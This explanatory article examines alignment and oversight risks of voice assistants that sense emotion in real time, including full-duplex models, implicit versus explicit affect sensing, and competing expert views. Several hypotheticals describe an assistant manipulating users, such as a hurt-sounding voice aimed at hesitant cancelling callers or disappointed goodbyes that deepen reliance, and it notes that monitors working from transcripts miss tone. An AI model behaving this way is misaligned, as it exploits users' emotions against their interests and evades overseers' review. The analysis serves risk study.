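# Alignment risks of voice assistants that sense emotion in real time

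## Voice assistants that hear and express emotion

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Early ones, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, turned speech into text and worked from the text. Since 2024, several companies have released assistants whose models process the audio directly, so the answer can depend on how a person speaks as well as what they say. These models also reply in expressive voices that can sound warm or worried.

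A voice assistant that detects distress or excitement could use that information to influence the person speaking. The people responsible for the assistant may struggle to notice, because much of the influence would come through tone and timing, which a transcript leaves out. They would also have little time to intervene during a live conversation.

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Dictation only types out what a person says, and OpenAI gave no separate count for Voice, so the number who hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT is lower but unknown.

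### What a voice carries besides words

Suppose someone tells an assistant "everything is fine" in a calm voice on Monday, then says the same words on Tuesday while crying, with a wavering pitch, a long pause before "fine", and a sob after it. Most human listeners would take the second statement to mean roughly the opposite of the first.

*Affect* is the speaker's emotional state. Researchers describe it either with categories, such as calm, sad or angry, or with dimensions. The two usual dimensions are *valence*, how pleasant the feeling is, and *arousal*, how activated the person is. Monday's speaker has mildly positive valence and low arousal. Tuesday's speaker has negative valence, with high arousal if they are sobbing in panic and low arousal if they are weeping quietly from exhaustion. The category "sad" would cover both kinds of crying. Dimensions also separate feelings that can sound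 alike, such as anger and delight, which are both high in arousal and differ mainly in valence.

*Prosody* is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech. *5 ways to have more natural conversations with Gemini* (Sun, 2025), a Google product announcement, describes much the same thing as "the rise and fall of our voices, the rhythm of our sentences". *Delivery* is everything the voice adds to the words, including prosody, voice quality (breathy, hoarse, tense), sighs, laughter and crying. Tuesday's wavering pitch and long gap are part of both prosody and delivery, while the sob is part of delivery only.

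A system that works from sound has to infer a person's affect (what they feel) from their delivery (how they speak). The inference can be wrong because delivery doesn't always match affect. An actor can cry on cue, and a badly shaken person can speak evenly. *Affect sensing* is the general term for drawing information about a person's emotional state from signals such as the voice. *Speech emotion recognition* is the narrower machine-learning task of assigning emotion labels or scores to recorded speech. An assistant can sense affect without performing this task.

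### From transcript to continuous sound

How much of Tuesday's crying can affect the reply depends on how engineers have put the assistant together. There are three main designs.

The oldest design is the *cascaded system*, a chain of separate models. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the user says. A large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind ordinary chatbots, reads the transcript and writes an answer, which a text-to-speech model reads aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now acknowledges that "information could be lost across models" and that replies were slow and stilted. In the example, the information is lost at the first step. The speech-to-text model writes "everything is fine" on both evenings, so the language model cannot distinguish Monday's remark from Tuesday's. It can still respond to emotion that the user puts into words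 ("I've been crying all day"), but not to emotion conveyed only by the user's delivery.

A cascaded assistant can still sound expressive, because text-to-speech has improved a great deal. In *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, Rechis and Cowen (2026) presented two new Google text-to-speech models as the company's "most expressive audio models yet". An assistant could use such a voice and sound full of feeling while having no access to the user's tone. Google has also offered a halfway design, which its *Get started with Live API* calls "half-cascade", where the model takes in audio directly but a text-to-speech stage produces the spoken reply. In this design the sound of a user crying can reach the model, but the reply's tone of voice can be based only on the written text and any instructions about tone that come with it.

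The second design is the *speech-to-speech model*, a single model that takes in and produces audio. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of the current system, was one. This design doesn't require converting the sound to a transcript, so a speaker's wavering pitch can influence both what the model answers and how the answer sounds. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in training.

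Advanced Voice Mode still worked in turns, with the system waiting for the user to fall silent before the model replied. According to OpenAI, it could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn and interrupt. People who are upset pause a lot, so a turn-based assistant could start talking over someone who hesitates before saying "fine."

*Full-duplex* models can listen and speak at the same time, so they do not need fixed turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, from the newsletter The Batch, explained the difference by comparing a telephone call with a walkie-talkie. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, released a full-duplex model named Moshi in 2024, and the chip maker Nvidia built its PersonaPlex on it. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released on July 8, 2026, brought the design to a mass audience as the default voice of ChatGPT for both free and paying users.

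### GPT-Live, step by step

GPT-Live processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking. According to OpenAI, it decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or use a tool such as web search. It can also say "mhmm" or "yeah", as people do to show they are listening, without taking a turn.

In Tuesday's sentence, the user's voice breaks after "everything is." A full-duplex model could then stay quiet, murmur something, or begin a sentence in a softer voice. Whichever it does, it receives more of the user's audio a moment later and can take that into account in its next decision. If the user starts to sob while the assistant is talking, the assistant can change course mid-sentence. The design permits this, but only tests can show how reliably GPT-Live responds to crying.

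The model that does the talking does not do all the thinking. For questions that need a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes the task to a more capable model in the background, keeps the conversation going meanwhile, and works the result in when it arrives. At launch the background model was GPT-5.5. When OpenAI opened the system to outside developers in September, it allowed them to choose. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes delegation to "a backend text model like GPT‑6 Astra or a third-party model". (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

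So even the newest design still works partly like the old chain. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the two models share the context of the conversation but run separately. OpenAI has not disclosed the architectural details. In OpenAI's published sample code, an application gives the background model the conversation so far as part of a written prompt, with an instruction to answer in two short spoken sentences. A user's sob would probably be lost at that step unless a person or component had described it in words.

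OpenAI's safety report on the release, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. That training covers the content of a difficult answer, but the less capable voice model, which is in direct contact with the user's emotions, controls the tone, the timing and whether to interrupt. Developers also influence the delivery, because OpenAI lets them set an agent's tone, pace and conversational style in written instructions that the user normally never sees.

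*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's own comparisons, raters who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes preferred the larger GPT-Live model to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 percent of the time. Speak, a language-learning company, found in early trials that the new model interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than earlier turn-based systems had. Both comparisons are with older products. OpenAI's raters judged how pleasant and natural a short conversation was, which can't show how months of use affect someone.

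OpenAI gives developers a transcript of the user's speech and the wording of each GPT-Live reply, so they can store and search conversations as they would with a chatbot. In a cascaded system, the language model receives only the transcript of the user's speech, whereas GPT-Live produces the transcript as a by-product and responds to the sound itself, which may include much that the transcript omits.

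### Sensing with a label and without one

People usually imagine that a machine reads emotion through *explicit sensing*, in which a component analyzes a voice and outputs something like "angry: 0.7". Other software can then act on the number, for instance by moving an irritated caller to a human agent. Some general-purpose models can do this on request. *Unified Audio Understanding and Extraction*, a third-party summary of Google's Gemini 3 models, lists emotion analysis among the data that a developer can extract from a recording, along with speaker labels and timestamps. Because explicit sensing produces a score, a company can log it, an auditor can compare it with the recording, and a user can in principle ask for it.

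*Implicit sensing* happens when a speaker's delivery shapes the answer without the system producing an emotion label such as "sad". A speech-to-speech model converts sound into long strings of numbers and computes its reply from them. If gentle answers tended to follow shaky voices in its training, a shaky voice will tend to bring out a gentle answer. Because there is no label, the audio is the only thing to log. The practical way to detect implicit sensing is to play the model Monday's recording and Tuesday's many times and see whether the replies differ.

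Google's "affective dialog", introduced with its Gemini 2.5 models, is a useful example because the company advertised the behaviour and let developers turn it on with one line of code. *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* explains that the model responds to the user's tone of voice, since "the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations". Google Cloud, which sells the models to businesses, attributed this to the single-model design, which processes raw audio and can therefore interpret tone, emotion and pace. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, when the setting is on, the model tries to infer the user's emotions from their voice and adapts its reply. Google describes a change in the model's replies, but no emotion label or score.

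The switch for affective dialogue is now disappearing. Google will discontinue the model that uses it on December 13, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, Google told developers that the next generation, released in March 2026, did "not yet" support affective dialogue and that they should remove the setting from their code. Yet Google presented the new model as more responsive to users' emotions than its predecessor. In the launch announcement that same month, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) wrote that it was better at recognising pitch and pace and at adjusting its responses to users' frustration or confusion.

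*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced the current models, Gemini 3.8 Live and a version with longer reasoning, on September 15. Google's documentation is inconsistent about affective dialog. Google Cloud's guide for developers says the affective dialog setting "doesn't apply" to 3.8 Live. The same guide says 3.8 Live includes another feature, which lets the model stay silent when nobody is addressing it, but doesn't say the same of affective dialog. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, written for a different group of developers, still explains how to turn the setting on but doesn't name a model that accepts it. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, the product page for the 3.8 models, doesn't list affective dialog as a feature, though it says Google's separate translation model preserves a speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

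The current Gemini Live models probably no longer offer affective dialog as an option. Google's documentation does not make clear whether they now respond to tone all the time or have lost some of the ability, although the March announcement makes the first more plausible. The difference matters to regulators and auditors because a developer can decline a setting and an inspector can look it up, while neither is possible with a general tendency of the model. Even the old setting had limits, since Google described what happened when it was on but did not guarantee that the model ignored tone when it was off. The distinction between explicit and implicit sensing also matters in law, because the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines emotion recognition by whether a system identifies or infers emotions.

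### Alignment and oversight in a spoken conversation

An AI system is *aligned* when it pursues what the people it serves want and would endorse on reflection, rather than something that only resembles it. When a user is crying, an aligned voice assistant responds in a way that helps them. A misaligned assistant might respond in whatever way keeps the conversation going longest, earns a high rating or closes a sale. *Oversight* is the ability of people to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it. The developer has the largest share of this responsibility, but companies that build on the model, regulators and users also have a part.

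The misalignment that most concerns writers on emotional voice assistants is *manipulation*, which is influence that exploits a person's emotions or weaknesses instead of giving reasons the person could assess. Suppose a user wants to cancel a subscription and sounds hesitant. An assistant that slows down and explains the cancellation fee has responded to the user's emotion and given a reason. An assistant that lowers its voice as if hurt, because hesitant people tend to give in when it does, has manipulated the user, even if its words are polite. This can happen without anyone having planned it. Good listeners also adjust their voices to other people's feelings, and a softer tone toward someone in tears is usually just kindness, so checking whether an assistant responded to emotion is not enough to identify manipulation.

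A related harm is *emotional reliance*, which means depending on an assistant for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other relationships. It can develop over many pleasant conversations, even if none of them is manipulative. According to the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI had red teamers test the model for emotional reliance and "scams and manipulation", among other things, before launch.

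The latest voice assistants combine a continuous emotional signal from the user with an expressive voice that replies without a pause. Each part existed before. Call-centre software has scored callers' voices for years, radio advertisers have long hired expressive speakers, and text chatbots can already flatter or console. Combining them creates a feedback loop. If the assistant softens its voice and the user's breathing slows, the model receives that change as new input before the assistant has finished its sentence. A person typing to a chatbot can reread a message before answering it, and a safety check can examine the whole message before it appears. In live speech, the user hears the first half of a sentence before the second half has been generated. Oversight therefore calls for a *streaming monitor*, a separate check that judges a conversation while it is still going on. OpenAI runs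 checks of this kind on GPT-Live.

Such a monitor also needs the audio, because a transcript leaves out tone of voice. OpenAI began one set of its GPT-Live safety tests by transcribing recordings of real users. In such transcripts, Monday's user and Tuesday's would look the same.

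## Four views of emotion-reading assistants

Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether an assistant should respond to a user's crying. Some think a system that ignores it will serve the user badly. Others think machines cannot tell what people feel from how they sound, and will hurt them by guessing. A third group worries that the guesses are accurate enough to be used to exploit people. OpenAI, which has released such an assistant, treats the risks as ones it can test for and guard against.

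### The case for responding to emotion

Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the field in a 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*. She drew on Antonio Damasio's studies of patients whose frontal-lobe damage left them less able to feel, and who struggled with decisions that other adults make easily. Picard concluded that emotion is part of how people reason, so it made no sense for computing to leave it out. She also cited experiments in which Clifford Nass and colleagues repeated classic studies of social behaviour with a computer in place of one of the people and got the same results. She argued that if people already treat computers socially, they will find computers that recognise and express affect more natural to use.

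Her main example was a computer piano teacher. When a pupil plays well and sounds pleased, the program offers harder exercises. When a pupil makes mistakes and grows frustrated, it slows down and offers encouragement, as good human teachers do, because pupils usually get frustrated before they quit. If the pupil seems distressed but is playing the right notes, the cause might be a moving requiem or a stuck key, and the program may need to ask the pupil which it is.

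Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that corresponds "with high probability" to an underlying emotion. She did not think a computer could read minds, or that one system had to work on everybody. A person's own computer could learn that person's patterns and circumstances, such as whether they had just climbed the stairs.

A student asked her whether it would be better to leave the subject alone. She answered that the worst outcome might be "emotion manipulation for malicious purposes", and that cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotions. The comparison looks weaker now than in 1995, because a full-duplex assistant can adjust to one listener mid-sentence, while a film plays the same way to everyone.

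Picard proposed a safeguard she called "affective symmetry", meaning that a computer that reads emotions should show people what it is reading. She got the idea from videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where she and her colleagues found that they liked to see the picture the other person was getting of them. This is easy with explicit sensing, since the program can display its score, but a speech-to-speech model that produces no emotion label has no ready-made output to show.

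Alan Cowen, the psychologist who led the voice company Hume AI until early 2026, made an alignment argument for emotional machines. *Why Building AI with Empathy Matters* (Shein, 2021) reports a talk in which Cowen imagined asking an AI for a delicious meal and having it cook his cat. He said more detailed instructions would not fix this until the AI could work out what he valued. In the science fiction where things go well, the AI "disregards its prime directive whenever it comes into conflict with human emotion". Cowen wanted real systems to learn what people value from their emotional reactions.

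Developers usually train a model partly by having people rate its answers. In a 2024 company announcement, *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, Hume AI's CEO, Alan Cowen, called such ratings superficial and said AI should learn "from proxies of human happiness". In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, he said that well-being includes both positive emotion in the moment and satisfaction with one's life on reflection. He proposed the same approach to both: "you measure it the best you can and then you optimize for it."

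Hume AI's best example, in *Speech-to-Speech Is the Hardest Problem in Voice AI*, is a bank's assistant asking a customer whether they recognise a suspicious charge. A confident "yes" and a slow, hesitant "yes" give identical transcripts, but a human clerk would ask the hesitant customer another question. Hume calls assistants that work from transcripts "emotionally deaf". Hume sells voice technology, but it is right that transcripts miss this signal, and the loss matters more when the signal is distress, like Tuesday's crying. Hume also concedes that speech-to-speech systems are still unproven over "long, messy, real conversations".

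Some psychologists outside the industry also see promise here. *In praise of empathic AI* cites early research in which third parties rated AI expressions of empathy above human ones. It adds that a more important question is whether the people receiving it feel listened to and understood.

The weak point in Cowen's argument is its reliance on "proxies". A relaxed voice or a laugh is evidence that someone is happy, but a system trained to produce these signs may find ways of doing so that leave the person no better off. Agreeing with everything they say would often work. The *Guiding Principles* of the Hume Initiative, Hume's own ethics project, warn of a version of this problem. When a system uses people's emotional behaviour to pursue someone else's goal, such as sales or engagement, "the AI can learn to exploit and manipulate our emotions". The *Guiding Principles* propose allowing only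 objectives aligned with the user's well-being, and Cowen said Hume would enforce the guidelines through its licence agreements. Such a rule can stop a customer from optimising for sales, but it does not make satisfaction at the end of a call a good measure of how the caller will be doing in a year.

Cowen's ideas may now have more influence at a large developer than they had at Hume. In January 2026 he and several engineers left Hume for Google DeepMind as part of a licensing deal, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume AI now describes its business as providing data and evaluation for other companies' voice models.

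### The case that the inference is unsound

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known scientific critic of emotion reading, argues that people express the same emotion in different ways and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. Recital 44, in the EU AI Act's preamble, lists three related shortcomings of emotion-inferring systems: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. For voice, these would mean that sad people do not always sound sad, that a flat voice may come from sadness or from a bad night's sleep, and that a pattern learned from speakers in one culture may fail in another.

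In October 2022, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told organisations to assess the public risks of emotion analysis before using it, and threatened to investigate those that acted irresponsibly. Hern (2022) reported in the Guardian that this was the regulator's first blanket warning that a new technology was ineffective. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, justified the warning by the harm companies could do if they made important decisions based on meaningless data. Computing's *ICO: Emotional biometrics "risky", may never mature* quotes him as saying that the products "may not work yet, or indeed ever".

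Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO warns of immature biometric* quotes Bonner as saying that incorrect analysis could lead to inaccurate judgements about a person and so to discrimination. Suppose an insurer's phone assistant scores callers for evasiveness. A claimant speaking her second language pauses to find words, the software counts the pauses against her, and the insurer sends her claim to its fraud team. She will pause on the next call too. Random errors would be spread across callers, but this error repeatedly affects the same people, which is why the regulator talked about discrimination as well as inaccuracy. Bonner also said the ICO had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements.

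In his 2021 talk, Cowen gave an example of how such errors get into a model. He said that people rating photographs labelled anyone in sunglasses as proud so often that the resulting pride predictor became a sunglasses detector. A voice model could similarly learn to treat an accent as a sign of mood.

The ICO was not writing about conversational assistants, though. The signals Computing listed in its report were mostly bodily, such as gaze, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture. The ICO's own announcement, *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), mentioned voice recognition as something industry already used successfully. It also promised guidance on biometric technologies for spring 2023. The part on emotion recognition was still unfinished when BABL AI's *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition* reported on it, with publication likely in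 2026.

So the warning applies to voice assistants by analogy. The analogy is strong when a guess about emotion informs a decision about someone, like the insurer's, and weaker when the guess only changes the assistant's tone, because a mistake then often does little harm. A cheerful user may be briefly annoyed by an unnecessarily gentle answer. A breezy answer could do more harm to a desperate user, but an assistant that ignored the user's tone might give the same answer.

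Hume AI accepts part of the scientific criticism. Its *Use case guidelines* tell developers that its emotion labels "should not be interpreted as direct inferences of how someone is feeling". Cowen's response is to rely less on the labels. Hume's models measure many features of the voice and face, most of which have no everyday name, and use them to predict outcomes such as whether a customer had a good experience. Picard's laboratory made a similar change. *Affective Computing: Challenges*, Picard's later reply to her critics, describes how researchers there stopped trying to tell joy from anger and instead tried to detect when a user was running into annoying problems with a computer.

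This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the scientific objection is mainly to inferring a named inner state from a sound, and a system can predict what someone will do without making that inference. But a company that can predict behaviour from a voice can also use the prediction against the speaker.

### The case that it works well enough to exploit people

Andrew McStay chairs a working group drafting a technical standard on emulated empathy for the IEEE, an engineers' association. He and Vian Bakir set out their concerns in a guest post about a partnership between Hume and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They agree with the critics that judging people at work, at school or in policing by their outward expressions rests on a faulty premise. But they credit Hume with "greater precision and credibility" than older emotion recognition, and they think combining such technology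 with a language model creates a different danger.

McStay and Bakir distinguish two kinds of empathy. *Weak empathy* is the ability to sense, profile and interact with people's emotional states, which AI does well and at scale. *Strong empathy* means sharing another person's feelings and taking moral responsibility for them, which they think AI cannot do. The danger is that a company will use weak empathy to imitate strong empathy. Users would then respond as they do to someone who cares about them, even though nobody has taken on the obligations that normally come with caring. The possible harms they list include deception, addiction, psychological dependency and "fiduciary misalignment", meaning doubt about whose interests the AI serves.

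An assistant can cause all of these harms even if it misreads what the user feels. A lonely person can become attached to an assistant with a warm voice that often guesses their feelings wrong. McStay and Bakir compare this with social media, where they blame harmful design choices for addiction and polarisation. The platforms could do that damage without correctly understanding anyone's emotions, because they could measure what kept people scrolling.

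Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feeling Machines*, a position paper from a spring school at Sorbonne University, that when a system seems emotionally attuned, people trust it more, talk to it for longer and disclose more. They mention early tests of Zara the Supergirl, a virtual character whose users were more willing to share personal thoughts when it mirrored their emotional tone. Yet this trust rests on what users project onto the machine. Chavan and colleagues want companies to tell people clearly that they are talking to a machine, but doubt that this will be enough, because even fully aware users can become deeply attached.

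Some of the better evidence for that doubt comes from a study Picard reported. Tim Bickmore, a doctoral student, built an on-screen character to support people through a month-long exercise programme. It asked about their feelings, showed some concern through text and gestures, and was open about its limited abilities. Users doubted that it had feelings but still rated it significantly higher than a purely task-focused version for trust, likeability and the sense that it cared about them, on both day 7 and day 27. Picard concluded that even limited emotional skill can improve people's experience over time. The result also suggests that people can feel cared for by a character they know does not care about them, so a disclosure at the start of a call may do little to prevent emotional reliance.

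The experiment did not involve a modern voice assistant, and nobody came to harm. *Feeling Machines* is an argument about risks and reports no new experiment. These sources show that emotional skill can win people's trust, which is needed both to exploit them and to help them.

### The case for safeguards built for voice

OpenAI holds that a developer can responsibly release an emotionally responsive assistant if it designs the safety work around speech. When it launched GPT-Live in July, OpenAI described testing the model on spoken prompts about self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, adding safeguards that can act while the model is talking, and monitoring reliance over the longer term. It reported that GPT-Live did as well as or better than Advanced Voice Mode in nearly all the areas it tested.

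One attraction of this approach is that developers can use it before the science of emotion is settled. Testers can play a wavering voice to the model and judge its response, whether or not such a voice really means sadness. Emotional reliance also takes months to develop, which limits what a developer can learn about it before release. OpenAI said it expected the monitoring to reveal "emerging patterns", which implies that it did not yet know what they would be.

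According to OpenAI's system card, the larger GPT-Live model scored worse than its predecessor on deliberately difficult prompts about emotional reliance (0.82, down from 0.88), though OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant. Its red teamers had identified reliance early on as one of the areas most in need of work, and OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust.

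Gradual harm is a harder problem for this approach. Its live safeguards respond to output that looks unsafe, which suits cases such as instructions for self-harm. But if an assistant sounds a little disappointed each time a user says goodbye, there may be no single moment when a monitor should step in, even though the effect on a lonely user could be considerable over a year.

### How a weak signal can still be dangerous

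The complaints that emotion reading does not work and that it works too well can both be true, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a company's voice assistant takes a million calls from people who want to cancel a subscription. Half of the callers are hesitant and half have made up their minds. The assistant can ask them to stay in its ordinary voice or in a hurt one. The hurt voice wins over some hesitant callers and irritates the decided ones:

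| Share who agree to stay | Ordinary voice | Hurt voice |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant callers | 20% | 30% |
| Decided callers | 20% | 10% |

If the assistant uses the same voice on everyone, it keeps 20 percent of callers whichever voice it picks, or 200,000 people.

Suppose the assistant also has a sensor that listens to each caller and guesses which group they belong to. The sensor is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This is a very poor way to judge individuals, because four of every ten callers it marks as hesitant are not. No one should lose a job or an insurance payout on such evidence.

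The company only wants to choose a voice, however. It uses the hurt voice on callers the sensor marks as hesitant and the ordinary voice on the rest. Among hesitant callers, 60 percent hear the hurt voice and 40 percent the ordinary one, so 26 percent stay (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20). Among decided callers, 40 percent hear the hurt voice by mistake, which lowers the share who stay from 20 to 16 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20). The overall rate rises from 20 to 21 percent, or 10,000 more subscriptions. For a sensor with accuracy *a*, the gain in percentage points is 5 × (2*a* − 1). It is zero at 50 percent accuracy, one point at 60 percent and five points for a perfect sensor.

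The net figure understates the effect on hesitant callers, the group the company was targeting. Compared with using the ordinary voice on everyone, 30,000 more of them stayed, but the hurt voice put off 20,000 decided callers.

An outside auditor would have trouble detecting a one-point effect by comparing a hundred calls with the sensor on and a hundred with it off, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of around six points. The company could compare half a million calls of each kind, where chance would typically account for less than a tenth of a point. It could then find out that the hurt voice was working, even if nobody there had decided to manipulate people and no single recording sounded scandalous.

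Combining readings from repeated conversations can make a weak signal stronger. If the sensor were used to detect a lasting trait, such as a tendency to give in, and its errors on different calls were independent, the majority reading over 25 calls would be right about 85 percent of the time. Real errors are often not independent, since software that misreads someone's accent on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday. Combining readings also wouldn't help detect a passing mood. Still, an assistant that someone talks to every day is close to what Picard had in mind when she proposed that a computer should learn one person's patterns.

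The example assumes that the sensor does better than chance and that callers differ in how they react. If Bonner was literally right that the data are meaningless, targeting gains the company nothing. If the hurt voice worked on everyone, the company would use it on everyone and not pay for a sensor. So an assistant can manipulate people with an expressive voice without sensing anything, and sensing adds to the danger only when it helps the assistant choose how to treat each person.

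Picard had used the same logic for benign purposes. She wrote that partial solutions "can still be of value" and compared emotion to weather, where a forecast that does much better than random will keep some people dry. If "agree to stay" in the example became "agree to call a friend", the same weak sensor would do some good. Her team once distinguished eight emotions with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing, but the data came from skin sensors on one person over several weeks. She warned against concluding from this that computers could recognise people's emotions 80 percent of the time.

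### Where the four views part

Part of the dispute is about facts that researchers can measure. The most basic is how far above chance a machine can judge emotion from ordinary speech, and for which speakers. A result close to chance would show that the ICO was right and remove most of the reason to hope for better-targeted comfort or to fear better-targeted pressure. With a moderate result, everyone's concerns could be valid at once, as in the cancellation calls. It also matters whether assistants on sale today actually change their answers when a user sounds upset, and whether an expressive voice changes what people decide or how attached they become over months. OpenAI's position also depends on whether monitoring can detect harms that appear only in averages.

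Better measurements would not end the argument, because the four camps also want different things. Cowen would let a system pursue well-being as measured by people's reactions and reports. The Hume Initiative's principles add that the people affected are "the best judges" of whether a technology serves them. That principle seems less convincing for a user who has drifted away from his friends but sincerely says that the assistant makes him happy.

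They also differ over what makes emotional influence wrong. Picard pointed out that people calm angry bosses and play music to cheer up their friends, and she saw a problem mainly where someone detects a feeling secretly and has bad purposes in changing it. On her view, a soothing voice is acceptable if the company is open about it and means well. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose a stricter test in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*. They think designers should make artificial entities that elicit emotional reactions which "appropriately reflect the entities' capacities and moral status". If an assistant cannot care about anyone, a voice that makes users feel cared for would fail this test even if the users end up better off. McStay and Bakir's objection to imitating strong empathy supports a similar conclusion.

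It is also unclear how to compare the two kinds of harm. The insurer's claimant suffers a serious injustice that she can name and perhaps appeal. The 30,000 extra subscribers each lost a little money, and most probably believe they changed their own minds.

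## How accurately emotion can be read from a voice

Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues built the program that won a 2025 contest on recognizing emotion in natural speech. Their paper, *MEDUSA* (2025), reports that the program chose the same emotion as human listeners for 43 percent of clips. Random guessing among the eight possible emotions would have matched 12.5 percent. Recordings of speech clearly contain some usable information about emotion, but too little for the best entry to match the listeners on most clips.

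The meaning of the 43 percent figure depends on how researchers decide which emotion is correct and on whether emotions have characteristic sounds at all. Psychologists have debated the second question for decades.

### Whether emotions have their own sounds

According to *basic-emotion theory*, developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman, humans evolved a small set of emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each has its own bodily changes and outward signs. If this is right, frightened people everywhere should sound somewhat alike, and a listener who doesn't know the language should still recognise the fear. The theory allows that people can hide what they feel, but someone who says "everything is fine" while grieving should usually sound at least a little sad.

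Klaus Scherer links the sound of a voice to *appraisals*, people's rapid judgements of whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it blocks their goals and whether they can cope with it. Each appraisal alters breathing and muscle tension, which change the sound of the voice. In a 1986 paper he predicted, for example, that an unpleasant event would tighten the throat and narrow the voice, that a sense of power would make the voice fuller, and that helplessness would make it thinner. On this account, vocal cues correspond to appraisals, and a word like "anger" covers several combinations of them. Two customers arguing with their bank may both be angry but sound quite different if one expects to win and the other expects to lose. Scherer also stressed that speakers, such as receptionists, shape their voices to suit social expectations, so some of what a listener hears reflects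 those expectations rather than the speaker's emotion.

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of *constructed emotion* is the least encouraging for people who build emotion detectors. She argues that the brain makes an emotion by interpreting sensations from the body, using concepts learned from experience and culture. If she is right, there is no reason to expect anger to have a single sound, since an angry person may shout, go quiet or laugh. The voice may still show how activated someone is, and perhaps whether the feeling is pleasant, but the listener works out which emotion it is from the words and the situation. Someone who heard only a sob might be unable to tell grief from relief.

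Two experiments with the Himba, a people in northwestern Namibia, show how much measured accuracy can depend on the method. Disa Sauter and colleagues (2010) told Himba listeners a short emotional story and asked which of two recorded sounds, such as a sob or a laugh, went with it. For the basic emotions, the listeners chose correctly more often than chance, even when the sounds came from English speakers. Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues (2014) instead asked Himba listeners to describe Western sounds in their own words. The listeners seldom named the expected emotion, and their descriptions mostly conveyed valence and, to some extent, arousal. Giving people a story and two options may have helped them find a category they would not have used unprompted.

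The best-known evidence for Barrett's view comes from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which she wrote with four colleagues, reviewed research on facial movements and found that adults scowled on only about 30 percent of the occasions when they were angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. People often cite the review against emotion recognition in general, but it does not assess voices. Its concerns about reliability, specificity and generalisability, which the EU AI Act's preamble also lists, apply equally to voices. Its warning about posed expressions applies too, because they show what people can do on request, which may differ from what they usually do.

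The 30 percent figure does not apply to voices. Arousal affects breathing and the muscles of the larynx in ways that speakers cannot fully control, which might make the voice a better guide to emotion than the face. But voices also vary for other reasons. Pitch marks questions and emphasis, and in Mandarin it distinguishes one word from another. People also talk louder in noisy rooms.

The main survey is a 2021 meta-analysis by Petri Laukka and Hillary Anger Elfenbein, which pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. People recognised a wide range of emotions in speakers from other cultures at rates above chance. They did better with speakers from their own culture, and this advantage grew with the cultural distance between the two groups. In a 2001 experiment by Scherer and two colleagues, German actors spoke meaningless sentences in angry, sad, fearful,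 joyful and neutral voices. Listeners in nine countries picked the intended one 66 percent of the time overall, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The figure was 74 percent in Germany and 52 percent in Indonesia.

Alan Cowen, the former head of Hume AI, worked with Laukka, Elfenbein and others on a 2019 study of prosody. They played 2,519 speech samples by 100 actors from five cultures to listeners in the United States and India. Both groups recognised at least 12 kinds of emotion, and categories explained their judgements better than valence and similar dimensions did. But the categories blended into one another. These results fit poorly with both Ekman's theory that basic emotions are separate and the view that a voice conveys only valence and arousal.

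These results fit Scherer's account fairly well, but they do not settle the argument with Barrett, because the speakers were actors. An actor playing fear wants the audience to notice it, while a frightened person on the phone to a bank may want to hide it.

### How researchers build and score a recogniser

Researchers train a speech emotion recognition program on recordings labeled by emotion. They then test it on other recordings, preferably of new speakers, and count how often its output matches the label.

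Recordings of actors are the easiest to collect, and researchers label each one with the emotion they asked the actor to portray. Sometimes the words also reveal the emotion, as in the eNTERFACE'05 collection, where writers composed each sentence to express its target emotion. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-audio both the recordings and the transcripts from this collection, and it chose correctly among six emotions up to 90.7 percent of the time. A company that advertises 90 percent accuracy may have tested its product on material like this.

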